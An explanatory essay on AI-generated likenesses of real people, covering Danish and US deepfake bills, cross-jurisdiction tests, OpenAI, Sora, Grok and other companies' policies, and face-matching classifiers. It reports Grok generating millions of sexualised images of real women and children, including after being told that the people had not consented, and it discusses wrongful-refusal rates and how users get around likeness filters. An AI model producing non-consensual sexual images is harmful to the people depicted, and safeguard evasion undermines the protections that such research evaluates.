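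How this applies is less clear when the man types his neighbour's name into an image generator and gets an invented face. Prosecutors could argue that he requested an image of her, or that he attempted to create one. The defence might answer that software can't receive a request in the relevant sense. But a law that targets requests could at least apply to him, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't apply until he publishes an image in which she is identifiable.

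### Bills in Denmark and the United States

Denmark is considering a broader right for everybody. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the government introduced the bill on 8 October 2026, after a political agreement in June 2025. The 2025 draft would have taken effect on 31 March 2026. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) reports that Denmark submitted that draft to the EU's system for checking national technical rules, and that the Commission sent comments in February. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, now hopes the law can take effect at the turn of the year. Stampe has a personal interest in the law because someone once turned a picture of the minister into a video without permission.

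The draft forbids making "realistic digitally generated imitations" of someone's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. The protection lasts until 50 years after death and applies to foreigners as well as Danes. Mondaq's *DK proposal to ban digital imitations of personal physical characteristics* explains that the characteristics must be unique to the person, such as appearance, voice and movements, and that an imitation is realistic only if people might confuse it with an actual representation. A distinctive walk could therefore be a protected characteristic, though a crude drawing of it wouldn't be a realistic imitation.

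Satire, parody and social criticism are exempt unless they amount to misinformation that could seriously threaten other people's rights or important interests. Euronews reports that the October bill keeps this exemption. A fake speech by the prime minister could be protected as a joke but lose that protection if it told people not to take an essential medicine.

Whether an image counts as an imitation depends largely on how Danish courts read the word "imitation". In ordinary speech an imitation copies something, so a chance likeness isn't one. On that reading, the picture of the unnamed singer would probably count, because the model learned the singer's face from photographs, but the café image wouldn't. If the courts looked only at whether viewers might be confused, both would count.

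Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* objects to placing such a right in copyright law. Copyright exists to create a market in which people pay for permission and works reach more viewers. A right modelled on it could lead people to license their faces routinely, when the aim was to stop fakes. The criticism has some force, especially for performers who may have to sign whatever a studio gives them. For a teacher who wants a humiliating video taken down, it probably matters much less which statute contains the right than how quickly the platform acts.

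In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would create a similar federal right. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the bill as protecting all Americans, not only performers. Online platforms would have to remove AI deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (Roll Call, 2026).

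An earlier version of the NO FAKES Act, from 2025, covered highly realistic computer-generated representations that were "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". A representation therefore had to be both realistic and recognizable as a particular person. By July 2026 the bill had moved to the full Senate, as Siler (2026) reports in *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

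### The five cases in different countries

The table gives the most likely results if a business used each of the five images in a realistic advertisement without anyone's consent, and no exception for news or satire applied. Several of these results are predictions, because courts have decided few cases about generated images.

| Case | California publicity law | German right to one's image | Chinese portrait right | EU data protection law |
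|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The named politician | protected | protected | protected | applies |
| 2. The unknown name | only if the advertisement prints the name | no, though other rights may protect the name | no, though other rights may protect the name | applies to the name |
| 3. The double in the café | probably not | unsettled | unsettled | unclear until someone links the image to the double |
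| 4. The unnamed singer | probably protected | protected | protected | applies |
| 5. The borrowed pose | only if the pose identifies the stranger | only if people who know the stranger recognise them | no | applies to the uploaded photograph, if the stranger is identifiable in it |

The answer for the singer in California is only "probably" because section 3344 requires knowing use of a likeness. A business that has never heard of the singer doesn't knowingly use the singer's likeness, though in practice somebody will tell it about the resemblance very quickly. Even without that knowledge, the business may be liable under the judge-made right.

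The neighbour's case depends on the caption. Section 3344 protects names as well as likenesses, so an advertisement with the neighbour's name under an invented face can infringe her rights even though it doesn't contain her likeness. Without the name, the same advertisement does not infringe them. A court can reach both results without deciding whether the user's intention made the picture one of her.

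Countries differ most clearly when a generated image copies a stranger's pose from an uploaded photograph. A stranger with an ordinary posture has no claim under California's publicity law. In China, the stranger could lose on the portrait right but still win compensation for the use of the photograph. In Germany, the result could depend on whether a brother or an old friend recognises the stranger's way of standing. On that test, the image-right claim would fail for someone with few acquaintances, or with no distinctive features visible from behind, but EU data protection law would still apply to the upload.

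The German rules on lookalikes help the double less than they first seem to, because those cases involved people who set out to evoke a celebrity. A German court could decide that recognition by the double's friends is enough, or that an image must have some connection with a person to count as that person's image. If the double sends the business a photograph and asks it to stop, the business can no longer claim in California that it didn't know about the resemblance. It could still argue that the face was never the double's, though most businesses would find it cheaper to generate an image of a different woman.

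## What developers refuse and whom they protect

In March 2025 OpenAI stopped trying to block all images of public figures. Its earlier DALL·E generators had filters meant to do this, though DALL·E 3 could still produce an image of the unnamed singer. ChatGPT's newer generator, 4o image generation, could often produce a public figure's face from a name alone, and OpenAI chose to allow this for adults.

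OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) extended the company's limits for people in uploaded photographs to public figures. OpenAI aimed to block erotic and hateful images of public figures, some violent ones, and any photorealistic image of a public figure under 18. Public figures could also opt out of being depicted at all. OpenAI hoped the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political images.

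Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gave fuller reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She thought that the company's staff were poor judges of what other people should be allowed to create, and that users kept finding good uses nobody at OpenAI had imagined. She argued that broad bans feel safe because nobody sees the jokes and lessons they prevent. Bans can also insult people, as when an earlier model refused requests such as "make this person heavier", implying that being heavy is offensive.

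Refusals also block some acceptable requests. When OpenAI re-ran its outside testers' attempts to get around the rules, letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to using the filters, cut rule-breaking results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%.

Jang wanted the same policy for public figures as for everyone else. OpenAI didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it created an opt-out list for "anyone who can be depicted by our models".

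That phrase could cover a few thousand people or nearly everybody. A model must have learned a person's face in training to depict them from a name alone, but it can depict almost anyone from an uploaded photograph. OpenAI's addendum offers the opt-out to "public figures", which suggests the narrower reading. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked what would happen with opt-outs for "normal" figures.

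An opt-out list also has to contain something the system can match. A name is enough to block prompts that use it. To catch a prompt that describes someone without naming them, or a photograph of them that somebody else uploads, the system would need a picture of their face. People who opt out would therefore have to give that picture to the company they are asking not to depict them.

### Famous names and private photographs

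Suppose a man wants a picture of a colleague in her underwear. If he types her name, the system will probably generate an invented woman, so he uploads a photograph of her and asks the system to change her dress to a bikini. Even a filter that listed every celebrity's name would let this request through, because the prompt contains no name.

A name filter protects people whose faces the model has linked to their names, and those people are mostly famous. Adding private people's names wouldn't help much, because prompts with those names usually produce images of someone else anyway. It would also block other people who share those names, just as a filter on a senator's name might stop a dentist with the same name from making her own birthday card.

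OpenAI used a classifier to sort uploaded pictures by whether they showed a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child or no photorealistic person, without needing to identify anyone. At launch, ChatGPT refused to edit photographs of children. OpenAI had the classifier treat doubtful cases as children, so ChatGPT also refused to edit photographs of some young-looking adults.

Users could still request a photorealistic child in a text prompt, provided the picture broke no other rule. ChatGPT would therefore make one image and refuse another that might look much the same, because the second began with a photograph of a child. OpenAI's rule for minors relied on causal origin, while a name filter relies on what the user asked for, the closest indication of intention available to a system.

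### Permission first in Sora 2

Six months later OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach to video. It released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025, along with a social app for sharing the results. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the system would not make videos of public figures from text, and it would also block videos that included any real person who had not agreed through a feature called cameo.

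Users made a cameo by scanning their own faces, and could then let other people put their likeness in videos, according to iAfrica. They chose who could use it and could later withdraw permission. OpenAI didn't have to work out whose face was in these videos, because the owner had registered it.

OpenAI kept extra checks on videos of real people, even those who had agreed to appear in other people's videos. The checks were meant to stop nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud, and they were stricter if the person seemed to be a minor.

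The rule on uploads did the most for private people. At launch OpenAI blocked all video uploads and restricted uploads of images that contained a photorealistic person. A rule like this applies regardless of who is pictured, so it protects a colleague in a holiday photograph as well as it protects a film star. But it also gets in the way of someone who wants to animate an old picture of his grandmother. It would presumably stop a realistic picture of a woman who doesn't exist, too, because "photorealistic" describes only how a person looks.

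Sora required living people to opt in before it used their likenesses, but the dead can't scan their faces to do so. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., some of them disrespectful, and OpenAI paused these in October 2025 after his estate complained. It then let the representatives of dead public figures opt out on their behalf. The opt-in rule didn't always protect the living either. The actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice appeared in Sora videos without his permission, and OpenAI expressed regret and tightened its filters.

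OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after a company called Cameo sued it, and on 24 March 2026 it announced that it was closing the Sora app, as AP (2026) reported. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 26 April as the end date for the app and website, and 24 September for outside developers' access.

iAfrica notes that OpenAI gave no reason when it announced the closure. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes it as part of a wider cut to projects that used a lot of server capacity. The closure therefore doesn't show that asking permission failed, and the product may return, as that title suggests.

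The closure of Sora, reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026), exposed a weakness in letting people manage permission inside an app. Someone can withdraw a cameo while the app exists, but a video that others have already downloaded stays in circulation. The closure also drew complaints from civil society about the lack of redress for harms that outlast the product.

### Grok and photographs of real people

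Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late 2025 anyone on X could ask that account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. Users began asking it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes the original pictures as "ordinary photos posted online".

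The requests multiplied on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

They estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 of the pictures, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated just over three million, but it also counted men and children, and anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate analysis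 of more than 20,000 images, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them.

The best-known figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that up to more than 23,000. Allowing for sampling error alone, the total could be roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls these images child sexual abuse material, but the count includes pictures of children in swimwear, so it can't show how many were illegal. The two estimates of the total also did not establish how many pictures showed real people, or whether those people had agreed. A great many almost certainly showed real women who hadn't. One wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a picture of herself.

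On 8 January, X limited image-making by the account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the account to edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", as DW reported. Because editing starts from a photograph, the system can apply a rule about editing even to a woman who isn't well known.

This restriction was still incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account now ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Gizmodo pointed out that X had set different rules for the account and the Grok tab on the same site. Grok's own app and website continued to let people make sexual images in private.

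Many rules about consent depend on the user's word, because the developer has no other evidence. But Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users told it that those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June 2026, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

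Regulators have been slower than users. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The Act mostly covers what people share with one another or find by searching. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it therefore couldn't investigate illegal images that the separate Grok service made for a single user. Ofcom's powers could cover a picture that the Grok account posted on X, but not the same picture if a user made it privately in the app. *X marks the spot*, a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the prime minister promised that month to close the gap, and that the offence of creating or requesting such images took effect on 6 February.

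By October, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. After X fixed a fault in its age checks, the regulator set aside its questions about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It promised another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

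The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. The ICO (2026) said it would examine how the companies had used people's personal data to generate intimate images, and whether they had built in proper safeguards. It is looking at the use of the original photographs, whereas Ofcom is looking at the generated images and their spread. The ICO has not announced a result.

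Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's sexual deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law and that the companies' changes didn't go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). The European Commission opened a case on 26 January and had not decided it by early December. Vergnolle argues that X should have foreseen the problem, since EU law requires very large platforms to assess their own risks every year, and none of X's three reports had assessed Grok.

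### What other companies forbid in writing

xAI already had a written rule. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 forbade users to depict "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", a year before the Grok account began undressing people on request. The rule was an instruction to users, and a user can break an instruction if the system lets them. It was also narrower than it sounds. A picture of a woman in a bikini isn't usually pornographic, so many of the January images may not have broken it at all.

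Google, Midjourney and Meta have different rules about which images of real people they refuse to generate. Companies revise these rules often, so the 2024 and 2025 versions described here may have changed.

Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses forbade users to impersonate anyone, living or dead, in order to deceive, unless they disclosed the impersonation. This rule depended on what the user was trying to do, and a labelled picture of Abraham Lincoln in a muddy street would have been allowed. A separate rule banned non-consensual intimate imagery, whether or not it was meant to deceive. Google was stricter with outside developers who used its Imagen models. By default they could generate images of adults but not children, and they couldn't generate images of celebrities under any setting.

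Midjourney's community guidelines banned nudity and sexual imagery, so the company didn't have to decide whether a naked figure depicted a real person. They also specifically banned offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities and public figures. In March 2024, ahead of the US presidential election, Midjourney blocked users from generating any images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. This protected both men but made it harder for people to use Midjourney to make fun of them.

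Meta's rules on harassment prohibited degrading sexualised pictures of people on Facebook and Instagram, whether someone had altered a photograph or generated the whole image. In 2024 its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions, considered two AI-generated nudes, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Both women were famous enough for the rules to cover them, but Meta enforced the rules promptly only for the American. It had put her picture in a database used to remove copies automatically, because the press had written about it. The press hadn't covered the Indian picture, so Meta hadn't added it, and it stayed up until the Board took the case. The Board pointed out that many victims of such images aren't in the public eye.

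All four companies forbid sexual images of children, and this is the only rule that is nearly the same across all of them. It applies whether or not the image depicts a particular real child.

### The policies applied to the five cases

The table shows how OpenAI's two 2025 policies would treat the five test cases, assuming the scene is harmless and everyone in it is an adult. The last column lists what a system would have to detect to protect the person concerned.

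| Case | ChatGPT images, March 2025 | Sora 2, September 2025 | What the system must detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The named politician | allowed, unless the politician opted out | refused without permission | the name |
| 2. The unknown name | allowed | probably made, with an invented face | a private person's name |
| 3. The double in the café | allowed | made | a match with a woman whose photograph the company doesn't have |
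| 4. The unnamed singer | allowed, unless she opted out and the system checks faces | forbidden, but made if nothing recognises her | the singer's face |
| 5. The borrowed pose | allowed | upload restricted | a photorealistic person in the upload |

Sora 2's ban on videos of real people would not have protected the double in practice, because the system had no way to know that she existed. The ban appears to cover her, at least if recognisable resemblance makes the video one of her. The same policy would have given much more protection to the stranger whose pose the user borrowed, because OpenAI would have restricted the upload before anything was generated, even though the finished picture probably wouldn't have been of them.

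The results change if the requests are sexual. ChatGPT's 2025 policy aimed to block erotic images in general, so it covered all five cases, including the neighbour and the double, without anyone having to decide whom an image depicted. X's editing rule would cover only the stranger's photograph, because the other four pictures start from text. For sexual content, private people get the most protection from rules that don't mention identity.

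Suppose a user uploads a teacher's photo from the school website and, without naming him, asks for a picture of him stealing from a shop, fully dressed. Neither a ban on erotic images nor a list of public figures protects him. OpenAI's current policy against convincing deepfakes of real people should cover him, but only if the system detects, with the upload as its best clue, that this picture of an ordinary man in a shop shows a real person who never did this.

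### Who should have to act

Critics usually complain that opt-out lists wrongly put the work on the person depicted. A singer, for example, has to find out that a generator can produce her face, find the form, prove her identity and then repeat the process for every other company. Until she opts out, the companies allow images of her. Private people are even less protected, since they may never learn that someone uploaded their photograph.

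Jang's answer was that developers shouldn't decide who is important enough to protect. That is a good reason not to draw up a list of important people, but it doesn't favour opting out over opting in. Requiring everybody's permission, as Sora 2 did, also avoids judging who is important.

The better argument for an opt-out is satire, since few heads of government will agree to be mocked. An opt-out seems a fair compromise for harmless pictures made from a name, because the people it burdens are mostly well known and many have agents who can opt out for them. It is much harder to defend for uploaded photographs. Developers should limit what users can do with those by default, as OpenAI did with children and as X did only after users had generated several million pictures.

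Even for famous people, though, an opt-out open to "anyone" is open to a president. If he opts out, cartoonists can no longer generate images of him, including the satirical and political ones that OpenAI gave as a reason for changing the policy. OpenAI could refuse his request and still accept the singer's, but then it would be deciding that he is too important to opt out.

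## How classifiers decide whether a face is someone's

A company can enforce a rule about pictures of real people only if its software can detect when a picture involves a real person. Developers use *classifiers*, which are programs that sort text or images into categories such as "allowed" and "not allowed". A typical system checks the prompt, any uploaded picture and the finished image.

### What each check has to go on

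The prompt check examines the user's words, which are evidence of what the user intends but don't show what the generated face will look like. A prompt for "a famous pop star" names no one, so it passes the check even if the picture turns out to show a real singer.

The input check can detect that an edit will start from a photograph of a person, which is some evidence that the face in the generated image will derive from a real person's. It usually can't determine whether the photograph shows the user or a colleague, or how much of the face will survive the edit.

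Only the output check can examine the generated face, and it tests for resemblance. If the face matches the singer's, the comparison gives the same result whether the user typed her name, the model drew on her photographs unprompted or the match was luck. None of these checks examines the training data, so they can't determine whether it included her photographs, which is what distinguishes the singer from the double in the café.

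In ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI also analyses the prompt and the uploaded picture together to detect malicious edits. Either can be harmless alone, but a request to change a dress to a bikini can be harmful when the picture is a photograph from an office party.

### Removing names in DALL·E 3

In 2023 OpenAI was still trying to keep all public figures out of its images. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT removed public figures' names when it rewrote users' prompts for the image generator. A request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became a request for "a political leader" doing the same thing.

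An early version of the model, which OpenAI tested with a small group of users, sometimes produced images of public figures anyway. This isn't very surprising. OpenAI replaced LeBron James's name with "a professional basketball player", which fits thousands of people, but a few of them presumably appear far more often in the training data than the rest. Outside testers also found that they could get a public figure by hinting at who it was. OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT refuse more requests, blocking more names and adding an output classifier that removed generated pictures of public figures.

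To test the changes, OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts that asked for public figures. One classifier picked out the images that contained faces, a version of GPT-4 that could read images identified the people in them, and human reviewers checked the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the version OpenAI released. If each prompt produced one image, zero in 500 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

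OpenAI then tried 500 harder prompts from real users in the early trial. It had already found these prompts likely to produce public figures, though they asked for public figures less explicitly. About 0.7% still produced images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts, and the image generator's own safeguards, such as the output classifier, stopped another 29.0%. The remaining 36.5% produced images without public figures. The system refused almost two thirds of the prompts in total, and these percentages don't show how many of the refused users had wanted a public figure.

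The labelling method limits what these results can show. In practice, a "public figure" was someone GPT-4 or a reviewer recognised. If one of the pictures had looked exactly like a local teacher, OpenAI would have counted it as an image without a public figure.

OpenAI learned from its classifier for sexual images that a prompt is a poor guide to what a picture contains. It first labelled training pictures by whether their prompts seemed unsafe, but unsafe prompts often produced safe pictures, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. One version of the classifier detected 48.4% of 64 difficult pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area. Training it on pictures with small sexual patches pasted in raised this to 64.1%, and checking three crops of each picture raised it to 78.1%. A recognisable face can also occupy a small part of a picture, so a check for likeness probably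 has to examine every face separately.

### Detecting a person without identifying them

OpenAI's 2025 classifier for uploads looks for photorealistic adults and children without identifying them. OpenAI tested it on nearly 4,000 images, about half of which showed a photorealistic person. The classifier detected 99% of those images (its *recall*), and 90.5% of its detections were correct (its *precision*). These figures imply that it also wrongly detected a photorealistic person in about one in nine of the drawings and other unrealistic pictures.

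It was much worse at telling adults from children. It labelled 97% of the photorealistic children correctly but only 77.6% of the adults. Since it missed hardly any people, it must have mistaken about a fifth of the adults for children.

Letting the chat model refuse requests as well more than doubled wrongful refusals on the outside testers' prompts. On prompts that OpenAI generated automatically to probe its rules, they rose from 10.1% to 17.0%, while rule-breaking results fell only from 3.1% to 2.5%. Both sets contained unusually difficult requests. On prompts meant to represent ordinary use, wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Most users would therefore rarely notice the extra caution, but it could be a nuisance to a satirist whose requests are often close to what the rules forbid.

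### How much the checks catch

OpenAI published more detailed results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. It let the model generate images from prompts designed to produce forbidden ones, and had an automated grader judge each image ten times. It then counted how many of the rule-breaking images each check would have stopped. The table shows results for the standard mode and the "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request before making an image.

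| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Share the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share the output check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Images both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

The two checks work better together because they use different evidence. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 bad images that the output check missed, and the output check caught 129 that the prompt check missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have missed about 2.9% of the bad images, but both missed 3.9%, so some images are hard for both checks.

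OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones, so it produced fewer bad images, but those that remained were harder to catch. The lower percentages for thinking mode therefore don't make it less safe overall. In both modes, less than 1% of all attempts produced a bad image that neither check would have stopped.

These figures combine every category of forbidden image, including likeness, violence and extremism. A system that caught almost every gory picture but missed most of the misleading pictures of private people could still do well on this test.

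OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 don't show how well it handles depictions of real people. One of its two models, which OpenAI calls Sunburst, let a forbidden image through on 1.09% of the test prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI also reports results by category, but it groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. Sunburst's rate for that combined category was 1.64%.

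For Sora 2, OpenAI reported likeness separately in one category, sexual content. Its checks blocked 98.4% of unsafe sexual videos that used somebody's likeness, compared with 96.04% of those that didn't. They also let through 97.6% of the acceptable videos in the likeness group. These figures measure how well the system filtered sexual content, not whether it could identify who was in a video.

### Comparing two faces

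To decide whether a generated face is the singer's, a system can compare it with a photograph of her. The software finds the face in each picture and computes its embedding, the list of numbers that stands for it. Developers train the software so that two pictures of the same person produce lists that point in nearly the same direction, as if each list were an arrow. A common way to compare the directions of two lists, *a* and *b*, is their *cosine similarity*:

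*similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)*

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the singer's photograph produces (3, 4, 0), one generated face produces (4, 3, 0) and another produces (0, 3, 4). As a vector, each list has a length of 5. The similarity between the singer and the first face is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96, and between the singer and the second it is (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48. The system also needs a *threshold*, the lowest score that counts as a match. With a threshold of 0.7, it would treat only the first face as the singer's.

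Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software from many companies, describes the threshold in *Face Recognition* (2026) as a way for the system's owner to carry out a policy. The mathematics doesn't determine where it should be. A higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed true matches. A company that wants to avoid refusing innocent images will choose a higher threshold than a company that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits from celebrities.

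The scores also mean different things in different programs. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A program from 2025 gave them a score of 0.41, which was a strong match for that program, while a program from 2014 gave them 0.56 and failed to match them. A score of 0.96 does not mean there is a 96% chance that two faces belong to the same person.

### Why the size of the list matters

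A useful measure of a face recognition program is its *false match rate*, which is how often it declares two different people to be the same person. Apple claims a rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones. That is low enough for a phone, which compares a face only with its owner's. A system that looks for any real person in a generated image must compare the face with everybody on a *reference list*, and each comparison is another chance of a false match.

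NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the standard formula. If the false match rate is *f* and the list contains *N* people, the chance that a face belonging to none of them matches at least one is

*1 − (1 − f)ᴺ*

This chance is roughly *N* times *f*, as long as it is small. The table shows the results for a false match rate of one in a million.

| People on the reference list | Chance of wrongly flagging a face | Average number of false matches per face |
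|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 8 billion | practically 100% | 8,000 |

A list of 10,000 celebrities would therefore flag about 1% of images that show nobody on it. A service that made ten million pictures of invented people a day would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them. To keep the rate at 1% with everybody in the world on the list, the program would need a false match rate of about one in 800 billion.

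Most of the flags could be wrong even with the shorter list. Suppose one in a thousand images from prompts without a name shows somebody on the list, as in the singer's case, and the system catches all of them. In a million images, it would correctly flag 1,000 and wrongly flag about 10,000. NIST describes a casino that compares 10,000 visitors a day with a list of 500 known cheats. The casino's staff can investigate the five or so false alarms this produces each day, but an image service can't investigate 100,000 a day.

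The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, meaning that a false match with one person doesn't make a false match with another more likely. Real faces break this assumption. A generated face with very common features may match several people at once, and one that looks like an identical twin may match both twins. If an average of one in a million comparisons gives a false match, checking against 10,000 people still produces an average of 0.01 false matches per face. But when the matches cluster, they affect fewer faces, so the system would wrongly flag at most 1% of faces.

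The average itself is less certain. NIST measures false match rates on pairs of people of the same sex and of similar age and origin, because those are the difficult cases. In its searches, false matches were perhaps 10 to 100 times rarer between groups than within them. Most of the world's eight billion people differ from any given person in at least one of these ways, so the true number of matches might be in the hundreds instead of the thousands, which would still be far too many to establish whose face it was. NIST also warns that some programs don't make a separate comparison for every person on the list. Some of these keep the rate of false alarms roughly constant as the list grows, and the formula doesn't apply to them.

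### How accurate the software is now

Face recognition has become very good at finding people whose photos are in the database being searched. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among portraits of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten programs. They ranked it first even when he searched with a picture from 2021 or one in which his head was turned 90 degrees. The demonstration used only one man's face, but it fits Grother's broader conclusion that the remaining errors mostly involve very poor pictures, long gaps in time between pictures, children and injuries.

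Some of the people most in need of protection are children. Grother reports that when a 2024 program from Clearview AI searched for people who had been enrolled in the database as young teenagers ten years earlier, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. A reference list that protected a child actor would need new photographs every few years.

Small faces cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows that when a face is only 32 by 24 pixels, a comparison between two different people can produce a high score. The background crowd in a generated picture may contain dozens of faces of roughly that size. A system that checked them all might falsely match some to celebrities, but ignoring them would mean missing a real politician standing at the back.

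NIST's tests also use photographs of real people. Error rates may be different for generated faces, and the programs that Borsukiewicz and colleagues used gave very different counts of how many synthetic faces matched someone. A developer would have to measure the error rate on its own generator's pictures instead of relying on one from a test of passport-style photographs.

### Some people's faces match more often

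A single threshold produces different false match rates for different groups of people. NIST has found that false matches are more common for women, for East Asian and African faces, and for the very young and the old, though there are exceptions. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that these differences occur even with good photographs, and can arise when a program's training data contain too few people from a group.

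The differences can be very large. Grother gives results for one program from 2023, with its threshold set for an overall false match rate of three in 100,000. The rate was about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. Suppose a reference list contained 100 people from each of these groups. If the comparisons were independent, the program would wrongly flag about 0.6% of generated faces that looked like young Polish men and about 75% of those that looked like elderly Nigerian women. A user who wanted a picture of an elderly Nigerian woman might have to try several times, and the service would probably never explain why.

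These are extreme cases from one program, with a looser threshold than one in a million. Other programs do much better. In NIST's more recent searches of a list of about 350,000 people, one program wrongly matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as East European women, partly because the list contained more than three times as many East Asian women. For another program, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of East European women.

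A developer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing its software carefully. NIST also recommends setting the threshold to suit the group with the most false matches. The higher threshold is fairer to users who want pictures of people from that group, but it makes the system more likely to miss real people from every group.

### Who is on the list

A system that compares faces counts someone as a "real person" only if they are on its reference list. Most lists would include the famous politician and the singer but not the neighbour, the teacher or the double in the café, so the system would treat their faces like invented ones. Whether someone is on the list has nothing to do with whether an image depicts them. Adding the double's photograph to the list changes the system's result without changing the picture or how it was made.

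An AI model that recognises celebrities without being given a reference list, as GPT-4 did in the DALL·E 3 tests, can still identify only the people it has learned to recognise. These people form an implicit list that nobody wrote down and that is difficult to inspect or correct.

To protect private people too, the company would have to add them to the list and store all their faces, including those of children and people who have never used an image generator. Keeping only the embeddings and deleting the photographs would help less than it seems to, because an embedding can be used to find a person in other pictures. A list built to prevent fakes could therefore also be used to identify strangers in a crowd, and a thief or a government might want it for that purpose.

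The list may also be hard to leave. NIST notes that some programs store faces in a complex structure to speed up searches, and that deleting someone from it "may not be a simple operation". A person who joined the list for protection and later changed their mind would depend on the company to remove every trace of them.

A voluntary list, such as Sora's cameo feature, is easier to defend. A short list also causes fewer false matches. But a classifier can't use it to recognise people who never registered, including most people whose colleagues might upload photographs of them.

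For uploads, a better method needs no permanent list. The system could compare the face in the finished image with the face in the uploaded photograph, then delete both embeddings. It would make only one comparison, so a false match rate of one in a million would stay at one in a million. In the case of the borrowed pose, the faces wouldn't match, which would be good evidence that the stranger's face hadn't survived the edit. If somebody uploaded a photograph of a teacher and asked for a picture of him stealing from a shop, the faces would match, even though he was on no list and the system couldn't identify him.

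A match wouldn't show whether the person in the photograph had agreed to the edit, since users who edit pictures of themselves would also produce matches. The system would still have to consider what the picture showed. The method would also miss an edit that kept someone's body but replaced the head.

Users can get around any of these checks some of the time. They may describe a person instead of naming them, alter a face enough to lower its score while the person's friends still recognise it, or switch to a generator that has no checks. A developer can lower the threshold so that weaker likenesses count as matches, but the system will then also refuse more pictures of people who don't exist.
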